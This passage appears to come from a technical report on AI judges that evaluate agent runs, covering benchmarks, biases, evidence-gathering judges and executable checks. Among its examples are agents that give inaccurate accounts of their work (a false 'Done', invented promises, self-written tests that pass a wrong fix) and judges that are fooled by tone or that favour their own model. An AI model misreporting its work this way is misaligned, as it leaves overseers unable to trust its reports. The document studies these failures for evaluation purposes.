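The 14-billion-parameter model did far better when it saw the whole run and was told to check each step, flagging all 200 of the faults that had been invisible in the reply and none of the 100 correct runs. With only 100 correct runs tested, though, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of a company's runs were faulty, about 40% of the judge's alarms would be false.

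The judge's results depended on its instructions as well as the material it saw. In a further test, the judge saw every step but was told to judge only the reply. It still caught every refund that the agent issued without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount, but it caught only 6 of 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy.

The step-checking judge read every step but did not check the agent's reply against those steps. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure correctly and then added an invented promise to its reply. The judge caught one of these promises, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. An engineer who wants to know whether an agent's claim that "All tests pass" is true should probably ask the judge explicitly to check it, although Mohammadi did not test whether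 a separate check of the reply would work.

### Accuracy on agent runs

Scripted faults are neater than real ones, so comparing judges with human labels on runs by real agents is also useful. AgentRewardBench, which Lù and colleagues released in 2025, contains web-agent runs that experts labelled for success, unintended side effects and needless repetition. Subramanian tested newer judges on 292 of these runs, using the shortened records without screenshots. The agent had succeeded in 92 of the 292 runs.

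For the four general-purpose models, precision (the share of accepted runs that were correct) was 77% to 89%. Recall, which here is the same as the true positive rate, was only 35% to 65%. These percentages imply the following counts:

| Judge | Successful runs accepted (of 92) | Failed runs accepted (of 200) | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 4 | 35% | 98% |
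| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 58 | 17 | 63% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 60 | 14 | 65% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 50 | 6 | 54% | 97% |

These judges accept few failed runs, but they reject between a third and two-thirds of the successful ones. Suppose Opus 5.5 had the same rates on 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are correct. It would accept 435 correct outputs and 6 wrong ones, so only 1.4% of the accepted work would be wrong. But it would also reject 559 outputs, 365 of them correct, so a company short of reviewers would still have to check more than half of the work.

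Part of this strictness comes from the threshold, which was a probability of 0.5. At the same threshold, Kev-4B accepted 81 of the 92 successful runs, but also 43 failed ones. Judges can be compared independently of the threshold by how often they give a random successful run a higher probability than a random failed one. Opus 5.5 does this 93% of the time and Kev-4B 89%, so a lower threshold might let Opus 5.5 accept more successful runs without accepting too many failed ones. The shortened record may also explain some of the strictness, because the judge had good reason to reject a run if the proof of success was in a screenshot or further down the final page. Subramanian did not test fuller records.

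Side effects were much harder for the judges to find, and the four models had F1 scores of only 27% to 34%. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. For example, 19 runs had side effects, so a judge that flagged 19 runs and got 6 right would score 32%. The exact figures are uncertain with so few cases, but no judge did well. The same models scored 84% to 90% at noticing that an agent was repeating itself. Repetition is visible in the list of actions, but a side effect may be visible only on a page that the shortened record leaves out.

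Judges came closer to human judgments when Wang and colleagues gave them the full set of screenshots and a list of subgoals. The 305 tasks have about nine subgoals each, and each subgoal depends on the ones before it. For every step, the judge had to identify the subgoal the agent was working on and assess whether it was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether the step completed it. People had labelled the same steps, and a second person had labelled them independently.

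The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, was right about whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for the second person. It was also nearly as good as a person at identifying the subgoal. It was much worse at judging progress, where it scored 74.7% and the second person 94.1%, and at judging feasibility, where it scored 61.9% and the second person 91.6%. (These last figures are F1 scores averaged over "yes" and "no" answers, so that the rarer answer counts equally.)

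Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective, and the human labellers did disagree somewhat more about them. But the gap between people was small, so this can't be the whole explanation. The judge also consistently leaned towards calling cases feasible. People marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while the judge marked only 5.1%, or 9.7% with reasoning turned off. More reasoning generally improved the other labels but made the judge too optimistic about what was possible.

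Judging all 305 runs with the best model cost about $250, or 82 cents per run, while human labellers needed 5 to 20 hours per run. It is unclear whether full screenshots explain why this judge did so much better than the ones on web runs, because the tasks, questions and measures also differed, and nobody has run the same judge on both kinds of record for the same tasks.

For coding agents, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, compared three judges with the majority verdict of three people on 200 runs. The judges read the execution log and answered four yes/no questions. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the people:

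| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read the files it needed, and no others? | 96.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Did it leave the system's setup alone? | 92.5% | 98.0% | 74.0% |
| Did it avoid wasting computing resources? | 93.5% | 98.0% | 48.0% |
| Did it do what the user asked? | 72.0% | 68.5% | 70.5% |

For the first question, the judge only had to compare the list of required files it was given with the log. For the last, it had to follow every action through a long log and work out whether the combined result met the request. All three judges struggled with this last question, which is the one an engineer most needs answered. Tang and colleagues report that developers' most common complaint about coding agents is that they break explicit instructions. The three judges are from 2025, so newer models may do better.

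The high figures in the middle rows should also be read with some caution. If an agent made unnecessary changes to the system in only 4 of 200 runs, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with people 98% of the time. That judge would score zero on Cohen's kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Do and colleagues report that kappa was near zero or negative for several judges on some checks, and they attribute this largely to how rare the violations were. Gemini 3 Flash's result on file reading is also good by this measure.

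### Position, length and style

Some of a judge's errors come from features of an answer unrelated to its quality. Position bias is the easiest to test for, by showing the judge the same two answers in the opposite order and checking whether its verdict changes. When Subramanian swapped the order on JudgeBench, Haiku 5.5 changed its verdict on 29.3% of pairs and GPT-5.6 without reasoning on 9.7%. The two reasoning judges changed theirs on only 1.4% and 2.6%. Position bias is therefore mostly a problem for weaker or faster judges.

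A simple remedy for position bias is to ask about each pair in both orders and average the probabilities. This raised Kev-4B's accuracy by 5.5 points on JudgeBench and by about 2 points on three other benchmarks. Rewording the question in several ways added no consistent improvement. Asking in both orders doubles the number of judge calls, and when a judge prefers whichever answer comes first, averaging only shows that its judgment of that pair isn't useful. A judge that scores each answer separately doesn't have this problem.

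Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a judge's bias toward length or style. RM-Bench isolates this bias by pairing correct and incorrect answers written in plainer or more elaborate styles. Subramanian found that when the more elaborate answer was incorrect rather than correct, accuracy fell by between 8.7 and 19.2 points for Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 without reasoning, and by more for most decision models.

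Padding alone seems to sway judges less than elaborate presentation does. In tests based on CALM, a collection of answers that researchers rewrote to expose bias, making the worse answer longer changed 3% to 6% of the general-purpose models' verdicts. Adding a made-up book or web reference to the worse answer changed about 30%, even for Opus 5.5 with reasoning.

Tone had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer in an angry tone changed 91% of the verdicts of Opus 5.5 and of GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Two models checked whether the rewrites kept the same content, and counting only those that did gave nearly the same result. The rubric told the judges to put correctness first, so tone should have mattered less than correctness even if rudeness makes an answer less helpful. Rewriting the worse answer in a cheerful tone had little effect, so the judges penalised hostility much more than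 they rewarded friendliness.

The rubric also told every judge not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone, so the length and style effects persisted despite that instruction. Subramanian did not run the tests without the instruction, so its benefit is unknown. Comparing answers with a reference worked much better. The decision model Jev lost 12.9 points on RM-Bench when the incorrect answer was more elaborate, but only 0.1 points when it had a reference. Checklists also helped some models but left a gap of at least 9.6 points.

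All of these tests used chatbot answers, so the effects may be larger or smaller for agents. The closing message seems most likely to cause a similar bias, because it is the part of the record that the agent writes for a reader. A tidy summary with headings and test counts could make a faulty billing fix look more convincing, even if the judge also has the log.

### Preference for its own model's work

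A judge may also favour outputs from the model it runs on. Mohammadi lists this self-preference among the known biases of AI judges, citing Panickssery and colleagues (2024). To isolate it, a researcher needs outputs from at least two models and reliable labels showing which outputs are correct. Suppose a GPT judge accepts 20% of a GPT agent's wrong patches but only 10% of a Claude agent's, and a Claude judge does the reverse on the same patches. If one agent's errors were just harder to spot, both judges would accept more of that agent's wrong patches, so self-preference is the likely cause.

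A judge's ranking of its own model doesn't show whether, or by how much, the judge favors that model. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge 14 models, including itself, and it placed four Claude models ahead of itself. They say this eased their concern about self-preference. But those four models led by only 0.9 to 2.9 points, and the judge may still have scored itself too high, in which case their true lead would be larger.

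In Mohammadi's support desk, a model also judged its own work. The 14-billion-parameter model acted as the agent in 60 runs, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of them, all because the agent had stopped too early. As the step-checking judge, the same model caught only 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 early stops that Mohammadi had inserted into scripted runs. This might be self-preference, but the seven faults it missed also differed from the inserted ones. In each, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded as if it had resolved the case, a pattern that never occurred in the scripted runs.

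Swapping the order of the answers cannot remove a judge's preference for answers written by its own model, because that preference doesn't depend on position. Using a judge from a different developer avoids the most direct form of this bias, but different models still make some of the same mistakes.

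## Judges that gather their own evidence

A judge that gathers its own evidence can look for a deciding fact that is missing from the record, a problem that switching to a judge from another developer doesn't solve. For example, the coding agent that passed 225 tests and reported "Done" had pushed its work to the wrong repository. An evidence-gathering judge could have opened the user's pull request before deciding and seen that nothing had changed.

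You et al. describe two ways in which evidence can be missing. The judge may not see the state the run left behind, such as a database row or a live page. Or it may lack outside knowledge, such as whether a dosage in a medical report matches current prescribing information. A judge that can't look this up has to rely on what it learned in training, and it may reject a correct approach just because it is unfamiliar.

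In one case from *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for evidence-gathering judges, an AI search tool had to find three films that opened on the same day in China and the United States in 2024. One of its answers was *The Beekeeper*, which it said opened in both countries on 12 January. The judge opened the Box Office Mojo and Wikipedia pages that the answer cited, found both opening dates, and accepted the answer. A fixed-record judge would have had to rely on its training for the Chinese opening date.

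### The checking loop

You and colleagues write a fixed-record judge as a single function, $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$. It takes the work $x$ and the supplied context $C$, and returns a verdict $\hat{y}$. An evidence-gathering judge needs a loop. At step $t$ it has a state $s_t$, meaning everything it has to go on so far. A policy $\pi$ chooses a checking action from that state, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$, and carrying out the action returns an observation, $o_t = \Omega(a_t)$. An update $u$ then adds the observation to the state:

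$$s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

When checking ends at step $T$, a last function $g$ turns the final state into the verdict, $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$.

For the billing bug, $s_0$ contains the engineer's request, the code change, the log and the closing message. The judge might then proceed like this:

| Step | Checking action | Observation | Update to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Search the test suite for a mid-month upgrade | No such test exists | "All tests pass" is no evidence about this bug |
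| 1 | Upgrade a test customer on the 14th, in a copy of the system | One charge | The double charge is gone |
| 2 | Look up the customer's plan in the database | Still the old plan | The customer has paid for an upgrade they don't have |
| 3 | Reread the code change for anything about dates | Upgrades now start on the first of the next month | The delay comes from the fix, not from the test setup |

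The judge rejects the change. A careful fixed-record judge might have noticed the new date in the code, but it couldn't have tried an upgrade. If the evidence-gathering judge had stopped after step 1, it would probably have accepted the change.

Under this definition, an agent-as-a-judge must do at least one of three things: obtain evidence, test a specific claim, or reconsider a judgment in light of another check. A judge that runs a fixed set of tests before deciding qualifies, but one that only averages five overall scores does not. A debate also qualifies if one model revises its view after reading another's objection, even if neither opens a file. The survey's category therefore includes judges that never look outside the record, which affects how to read its benchmark results.

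### Four design elements and how they fail

When planning, the judge decides what to check and where to look. For the billing fix, it might list three claims (one charge, an immediate upgrade, no messages to real customers) and a source for checking each, such as the payments table or the outgoing mail log. DREAM, a system that evaluates research reports, writes a set of fact checks for each report before evaluating it.

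A judge's plan can lead it to check the wrong thing. In one AJ-Bench case, an agent had to find a bug in a neural network, where one layer expected 256 inputs instead of 512. The agent changed an unrelated line. The judge read the whole file but focused on the effects of the agent's edit and never checked the faulty layer's dimensions. Shi and colleagues classify this as misreading a tool's output, but the judge also failed to ask the right question.

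In a study by You et al. of 34 judges that use tools, 17 could run code and 13 could search the web, but only two could operate a graphical interface or similar environment. Judges with tools can still go wrong, either because a tool returns poor evidence or because the judge misuses good evidence. In another AJ-Bench case, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder. The judge compared the files, found seven duplicate pairs, and confirmed that the agent had left one copy of each pair behind. It considered the correct reading of the instruction, under which no copy should remain, but called the agent's interpretation "defensible" and accepted it.

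A judge's memory stores findings for later checks. Most of these judges keep only notes from the current case, but a few also save lessons for later cases, such as a collection of past failures. A mistake in the notes can affect every check that follows. If the judge wrongly records that the test customer got the upgrade immediately, it has no reason to look at the start date again. Notes that carry over between cases can also expose one customer's data in another's review.

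Several agents can also share the checking. For example, one could test the charges while another looks for side effects and a third tries to refute their findings. When agents work in sequence, early mistakes limit what later agents can do. In GEMA-Score, which evaluates medical reports, one agent extracts the clinical findings that others then score, so the others may never see a finding it misses. When agents debate, the majority can persuade a correct minority to change its position. Agents that work separately need a rule for combining their results, such as a vote, and that rule can introduce errors of its own.

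These failures are hard to audit because a verdict backed by many checks looks well supported even if one of the checks was wrong. Since the judge is also an agent, someone may have to read its log as well as the log of the agent it reviewed.

### Choosing the next check and stopping

A fixed workflow runs the same checks every time. For billing changes, it might run the tests, upgrade a test customer and count the charges. The judge is then predictable and easy to audit, but it would have missed the postponed upgrade unless somebody had thought to include the start date in the checks. A judge can also plan its checks for the particular case and then run them without changing the plan. An adaptive judge chooses each check based on what it has just found. In the table, for example, it looked at the code again after finding the old plan in the database.

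An earlier version of the survey by You and colleagues calls fixed designs procedural and adaptive ones reactive. It also describes "self-evolving" judges, which rewrite their own criteria as they work, and warns that they are hard to keep stable. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes judges that monitor each of an agent's decisions as it works, which could let them catch a live-card charge before the agent makes a second one.

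A fixed workflow ends after its last step, but an adaptive judge needs a rule for when to stop. It can stop when several agents agree, when further discussion no longer changes the result, when it has enough evidence, or when it runs out of budget. Evaluation Agent, which assesses AI-generated images and video, tracks how much new information it is gaining and stops once it has enough. You et al. caution that none of these signals shows how likely the verdict is to be right. For example, several agents can agree because they share a mistake.

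Stopping early is also riskier when accepting work than when rejecting it. One confirmed failure is enough to reject the billing fix, but the judge should check every requirement before accepting it. When Shi and colleagues let a judge take more turns, its scores improved on every type of task they tested, with slides and text documents improving most. The gains were largest when the turn limit was low to begin with.

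### DevAI and the first agent-as-a-judge

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term, along with DevAI, a benchmark of 55 small AI-development tasks. In one task, the agent must write a program that recognises emotions in speech, saves its accuracy to a named file and lets users upload recordings. The tasks have 365 requirements, many of which depend on earlier ones. Three coding agents, all running on GPT-4o, had 30 minutes for each task.

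Three of the paper's authors then judged whether the agents had met each requirement. Any two of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of requirements, depending on the pair and the coding agent. They debated these cases until they reached a consensus, which became the reference label.

The judge had up to eight modules, which could map the project's structure, locate the files relevant to a requirement, read them, search the code, retrieve passages from the agent's log, keep track of earlier verdicts, plan further actions, and prompt a model to decide whether the evidence satisfied the requirement. As the paper describes them, these modules select and read material but don't run the submitted program. At least one human evaluator didn't run anything either, and reported "just eyeballing the code for correctness". DevAI is therefore mainly evidence that a judge benefits from finding the right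 files, and is weaker evidence about judges that test whether the software works.

The benefit was large. For OpenHands, one of the three coding agents, the published percentages imply roughly these error rates:

| Judge | Agreement with human consensus | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-record, without the log | 60% | 17% | 93% |
| Fixed-record, with the log | 71% | 66% | 74% |
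| Evidence-gathering, without the log | 90% | 89% | 92% |
| Evidence-gathering, with the log | 90% | 89% | 91% |

Without the log, the fixed-record judge rejected most of the requirements that the agent had met. With the log, it accepted 43.2% of all requirements, close to the 42.9% that the humans accepted, but it often accepted different ones. A company that compared only the overall pass rates would have overestimated the judge's accuracy.

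Across the three coding agents, the evidence-gathering judge agreed with the consensus on 84% to 92% of requirements. The individual evaluators averaged 85% to 89%, and a majority vote among them reached 94% to 95%. Zhuge and colleagues conclude that their judge could be more useful than an average individual evaluator. This seems fair, although the best of the three evaluators beat the judge on two of the three coding agents. The evaluators had an advantage because they had helped set the consensus.

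Zhuge and colleagues also added the modules one at a time. On OpenHands, a judge that could only ask the model a question agreed with the consensus 65.0% of the time. Adding a map of the project raised agreement to 76.0%, then adding the ability to read files raised it to 82.2%, and adding the ability to locate the relevant files raised it to 90.4%. Adding code search lowered agreement to 86.1%, so they removed that module.

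Planning and memory didn't help either. The version with planning scored 88.5% and the one with memory 88.0%. A gap of two points is only about eight requirements, so this is weak evidence of harm, but neither version improved the score. Zhuge and colleagues suspect that once the judge had a record of accepting one requirement, it accepted related ones too readily. The projects also had only a few hundred lines of code, which usually all fitted in the model's context. Search and memory may help more in a large billing system.

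A judge that does well on DevAI may still be unable to assess some things a reviewer cares about. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025) notes that DevAI focuses on program execution and output format, and doesn't comprehensively assess engineering quality. A fix that works but is hard to maintain could therefore pass.

### AJ-Bench: the same judge with and without tools

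AJ-Bench covers more kinds of work, with 155 tasks and 516 recorded runs. In the search tasks, the agent gathers facts from the web. In the data tasks, it changes files or a Postgres database. In the office tasks, it edits slides, text documents or spreadsheets through a graphical interface. For the data and office tasks, Shi and colleagues re-ran the recorded actions to recreate the final state, which the judge could then explore with tools.

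The reference labels for these two groups come from hard-coded scripts that check the final state, followed by manual inspection. For some of the search tasks, the label is a majority vote of six language models, a weaker standard.

Shi and colleagues tested two models on the full benchmark, with and without tools. With tools, GPT-5 mini's average F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3. Because each model is compared with itself, this is much better evidence for tools than a comparison of unrelated judges. The best fixed-record judge was a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, at 75.1. DeepSeek with tools beat it by about two points, but GPT-5 mini with tools scored lower, so tools only sometimes make up for a weaker model. All of these models date from 2025.

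The gains were largest on office tasks, where GPT-5 mini improved by 31 points on slides, and smallest on database tasks, where it improved by 1.8 points and DeepSeek by 6.4. The small database gains are surprising, since a missing database row is the standard example of why judges should gather their own evidence. The reason may be that a judge can already infer much of a database's final state from the log of commands, but can't tell much about a slide from a list of clicks.

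F1 ignores how many failed runs the judge correctly rejects. In the office tasks, about half of the runs were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would score about 67, more than GPT-5 mini managed without tools. The two error rates show more clearly what tools did for DeepSeek:

| Task | Wrong work accepted, without tools | With tools | Correct work rejected, without tools | With tools |
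|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth web search | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |
| Files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| Database | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
| Slides | 11% | 11% | 54% | 21% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |

With tools, DeepSeek became much better at recognising correct work, but it still accepted half of the failed runs on file tasks, and it accepted more wrong work than before on in-depth search. Suppose it judged 1,000 outputs, 800 of them correct, at its file-task rates. Tools would raise the number of correct outputs it accepted from 556 to 731, but it would accept about 99 of the 200 wrong ones with or without them. The engineer would have fewer good changes to reread, but just as many faulty ones would reach the billing system. On some tasks, tools reduced false acceptances more for GPT-5 mini. On spreadsheets, for example, its rate fell from 37% to 9%.

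In most of DeepSeek's remaining errors (about 78% to 100%, depending on the task), it had used its tools but then misread the result or drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Few errors came from a lack of evidence, and it almost never chose the wrong tool. Some errors may not be the model's fault. In one case, an agent had to find a maths paper and rename it `answer.html`, but never did. The judge looked for the file and wrote that the agent had not created it, yet the system recorded a pass.

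Extra reasoning didn't reliably fix this, although it helps fixed-record judges a lot on hard questions. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek did about equally well with and without reasoning.

Tools help fairly consistently across models, but the benefit depends on the setup. Shi and colleagues tried four more models on three types of task, and tools improved 11 of the 12 results. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lost 7 points on file tasks. Under a different agent framework, GPT-5 mini did worse on broad web searches with tools than without. Some of the sets are also small (the one for text documents has only 24 runs), so the results for individual task types are less certain than the overall gain.

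### Why answer pairs show no clear advantage

You and colleagues compared five agentic judges with three judges that only reason, using benchmarks in which the judge picks the better of two answers. Their results are much less favourable to tools. The table shows the accuracy of five of the eight:

| Judge | How it works | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Runs code while judging | 83.7% | 66.7% |
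| VerifiAgent | Chooses tools by type of reasoning | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Several checkers each test one aspect | 66.9% | 44.8% |
| Think-RM | Reasoning only | 73.9% | 64.6% |
| RM-R1 | Reasoning only | 72.4% | 67.7% |

TIR-Judge is far ahead on RM-Bench but slightly behind RM-R1 on JudgeBench. The other agentic judges do worse than the reasoning judges on both benchmarks. On JudgeBench, VerifiAgent and Multi-Agent Verification score below the 50% expected from guessing. Both were designed to check individual answers, so the pairwise format may not suit them.

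This comparison can't isolate the effect of tools, because the judges run on different models with different training. TIR-Judge leads by 8 points on the maths questions in RM-Bench and by 12 on code, where running a program should help. But it also leads by 11 points on chat, where running a program seems unlikely to help, so part of its advantage probably comes from its model or training. All eight judges are also small. In Subramanian's tests, the newer Qwen3.5-4B did much better on JudgeBench by reasoning alone.

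More importantly, these benchmarks give the judge very little to investigate. It is given the question and both answers, and there is no repository to open or database to query. A judge might still run code to test a calculation or search for a fact, but a good reasoning model can often work out the better answer without doing so. The judge also has to choose one of the two answers, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it can recognize when it has too little evidence to decide.

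The survey's results and AJ-Bench are compatible because tools help most when the deciding fact isn't in the record, while a good reasoning model can do just as well without them on self-contained questions. If the billing bug were a JudgeBench question, the judge would see two patches and choose one. Tools wouldn't help, because it would have no system in which to upgrade a customer on the 14th.

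### Cost, delay and side effects

On DevAI, the evidence-gathering judge cost $30.58 to run and the fixed-record judge $29.63. The costs were close because the fixed-record judge had no way to pick out the relevant material. But the evidence-gathering judge took 118 minutes, while the fixed-record judge took 11. The three human evaluators took 86.5 hours in total, which Zhuge and colleagues price at $1,297.50 by assuming a wage of $15 an hour. That wage is very low for an expert, but few companies would have three people review everything and then debate it. Each evaluator's first pass, which took about 19 hours on average, is a fairer comparison.

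Judges that have to run software or operate a desktop could cost more. Shi and colleagues give no prices, but they say agentic judging is substantially more expensive, and their budget limited the full test to two models.

The delay is harder to remove, because each check may depend on the result of the one before. A company with 1,000 runs a week can start many judges at once, so slow checking doesn't create the same shortage as slow human review. The delay matters more when someone is waiting for the verdict, or in training, when a model needs feedback on a huge number of attempts. A judge can save time by gathering evidence only when the record doesn't contain enough, as OpenReward does with web searches. But the judge then has to detect that something is missing, and the one that accepted an invented subscription cancellation with 0.92 confidence would not have run a search.

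A judge that can act on a system can also damage it. You et al. list unintended side effects, misuse of tools, and hostile text in the material a judge inspects among the risks, but they give no figures for how often these problems occur. In the case of the billing bug, a judge that tries an upgrade on the live system might charge a real card or send a customer an invoice. It could also destroy evidence by running a test suite that resets the database and deletes the record of the second charge. And if it checks five candidate fixes in the same environment, changes left by the first could affect the verdict on the second.

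Read-only access prevents most of this, but then the judge can't try an upgrade. A better solution is to rebuild each run in its own copy of the system, as Shi and colleagues do, with office tasks on separate cloud machines. This works because they left out tasks whose final state was not reproducible. Rebuilding a real billing run could be harder, since repeating the agent's actions might send the same emails again unless the copy blocks outgoing mail. The copy also has to behave like the real system. If its stand-in for the payment provider never charges twice, the judge will see a single charge whether or not the agent fixed the bug.

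## Tests, state checks and proofs beside learned judges

An executable check, such as a test that counts the charges after a mid-month upgrade, can settle part of the billing bug without a judge. It normally gives the same verdict every time, and a confident closing message has no effect on it. But it covers only what somebody wrote into its rule. The three common types differ in what a pass establishes:

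| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | The code gives the expected results in the tested cases | Untested cases, whether the expected results are right, whether anyone can maintain the code |
| Query of application state | A database, file or setting holds the expected values | Anything the query doesn't read |
| Formal proof checked by a program such as Lean | The formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms | Whether that statement is the intended theorem, and whether the result matters |

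### What it means to pass the tests

Each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified comes from an issue that developers resolved in an open-source Python project. Each problem has two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes both before and after the fix, and is there to catch patches that break something else. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests, and its patch has to pass all of them.

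In 2024, OpenAI chose these 500 problems from 1,699 candidates after three software engineers had reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many flawed tests still got through. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of these problems.

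In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a specific implementation that the issue didn't specify. For example, the tests for one problem import a function named `get_annotation`, which doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functionality that the issue didn't describe. One issue described a single missing solution to an equation, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three issues, so models often fixed the one described and failed the tests for the other two.

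OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It found 82 flawed problems, about 16% of the 500, and there may be more among those it didn't audit. Such flaws mostly cause false rejections, but they can also reward a model for what it remembers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

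Tests can also pass work that a project's developers would reject. METR found this when it had open-source maintainers review agent-written patches, which came from five models and covered 95 issues. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They couldn't run the tests, so METR told them that the patches had passed.

The maintainers accepted 68% of human-written patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests after this adjustment, and 34.9 points lower before it.

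Maintainers' objections to minor details don't seem to explain the gap. METR got very similar results when it counted every patch that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The gap varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, though, so that figure may reflect the reviewer as much as the tests.

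METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fails half the time. It was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, but it is confident that the tests greatly overstate the figure.

For its main results, METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this, it showed them 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but neither sample was random. METR's patches came from only three projects, and OpenAI searched where flawed tests were most likely. It is still unclear how often the benchmark's tests reject good work.

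### Checking the application instead of the screen

A state check reads the result directly from the application. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with an average of 6.9 checks per task. Depending on the application, the checking program might query a database, read a saved file, or get the contents from the running application.

In one task, the agent has to arrange a piano piece for piano, violin, viola and cello. The checks confirm that the score has exactly four parts and exactly four staccato marks. Another check requires at least 52 notes, the number the finished arrangement should have, but on its own it would also pass a score with 52 wrong notes.

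To compare such programs with an AI judge, Wei and colleagues had people label completed runs from 120 tasks. The judge and the program then assessed the same runs using the same checklists. The judge first read the agent's actions and reasoning to find the steps most likely to contain evidence for each checklist item. It then examined the screenshots from those steps and could request more. The judge therefore gathered some of its own evidence, but only from the record of the run, while the program could read the application's final state.

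| | Agreed with people on the whole task | Agreed with people on individual checklist items |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded program | 113 of 120 (94.2%) | 97.3% |
| AI judge | 95 of 120 (79.2%) | 92.2% |

The judge trails the program by about 5 points on individual items but by 15 on whole tasks, because a run succeeds only if it passes every item. With seven items per task and independent errors, a judge that is right on 92.2% of items would get all seven right 57% of the time, compared with 83% for the program. Both did better than this on whole tasks, probably because errors cluster in the same runs and because a wrong answer on one item doesn't change the verdict if the run fails another.

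In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to enter "alpha" in one cell and "beta" in the next. It typed "alpha beta" into the first cell, and the text spilled across the grid line, so the sheet looked about right in a screenshot. A program that reads the workbook finds both words in the first cell and nothing in the second. In another task, which relied heavily on the terminal, the deciding evidence was an error message and a missing output file. A screenshot shows only the part of the terminal in view.

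Wei and colleagues kept only tasks whose results a program could check, which favours the program. The agreement figures don't distinguish between accepting wrong work and rejecting correct work. The judge might also have done better if it could have opened the workbook. The result is good evidence that a program beats a judge working from screenshots when the requirements are exact, but it doesn't settle how the program would compare with a judge that can query the application.

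### Who checks the tests?

AI models wrote OpenComputer's checking programs, and the early versions were much less reliable than the final ones. To find mistakes, Wei and colleagues had an agent carry out 450 fairly simple tasks, then compared the programs' verdicts with those of an AI judge. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the researchers attributed 76 of these to errors in the programs. A model could then revise a program up to three times, but it couldn't change the recorded run or the task's expected outcome. These revisions resolved 68 of the 76.

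One of these errors involved darktable, a photo editor. The agent imported three images, gave each a star rating, and tagged them all "batch_processed". The judge found that the agent had met all ten criteria, but the program marked four of them as failed, all concerning the tag. The program looked for tag names in `library.db`, while darktable keeps them in `data.db`. The query returned an error, and the program counted it as a failure by the agent.

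On the 120 runs that people had labelled, these repairs raised the programs' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%. Before the repairs, the programs were only 6 points ahead of the judge. The less accurate judge helped to improve the programs because it made different mistakes. For example, a judge that looks at screenshots can see a tag without knowing which file contains it.

The method can't find mistakes that the judge and the program share. They agreed on 291 of the 450 tasks, and some of those verdicts may have been wrong. The method can also make a correct program worse, because each repair is meant to make the program match the judge. The comparison with human labels is therefore better evidence of improvement than the number of repairs.

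Coding agents raise the same problem when they write tests for their own changes. Suppose the billing agent again postpones every upgrade and writes a test that expects one charge and a start date on the first of the next month. The test contains the same misunderstanding as the code, so it passes, and the agent can truthfully report "All tests pass".

An engineer can catch some bad tests by running them on the old code. If a test for the double charge passes there, it doesn't detect the bug. She can also run the test on several correct fixes written in different ways, to see whether it passes with only one particular implementation. But the agent's test for the postponed upgrade would correctly fail on the old code, because that code does charge twice. To find the problem with this test, someone has to compare its expected start date with the original request.

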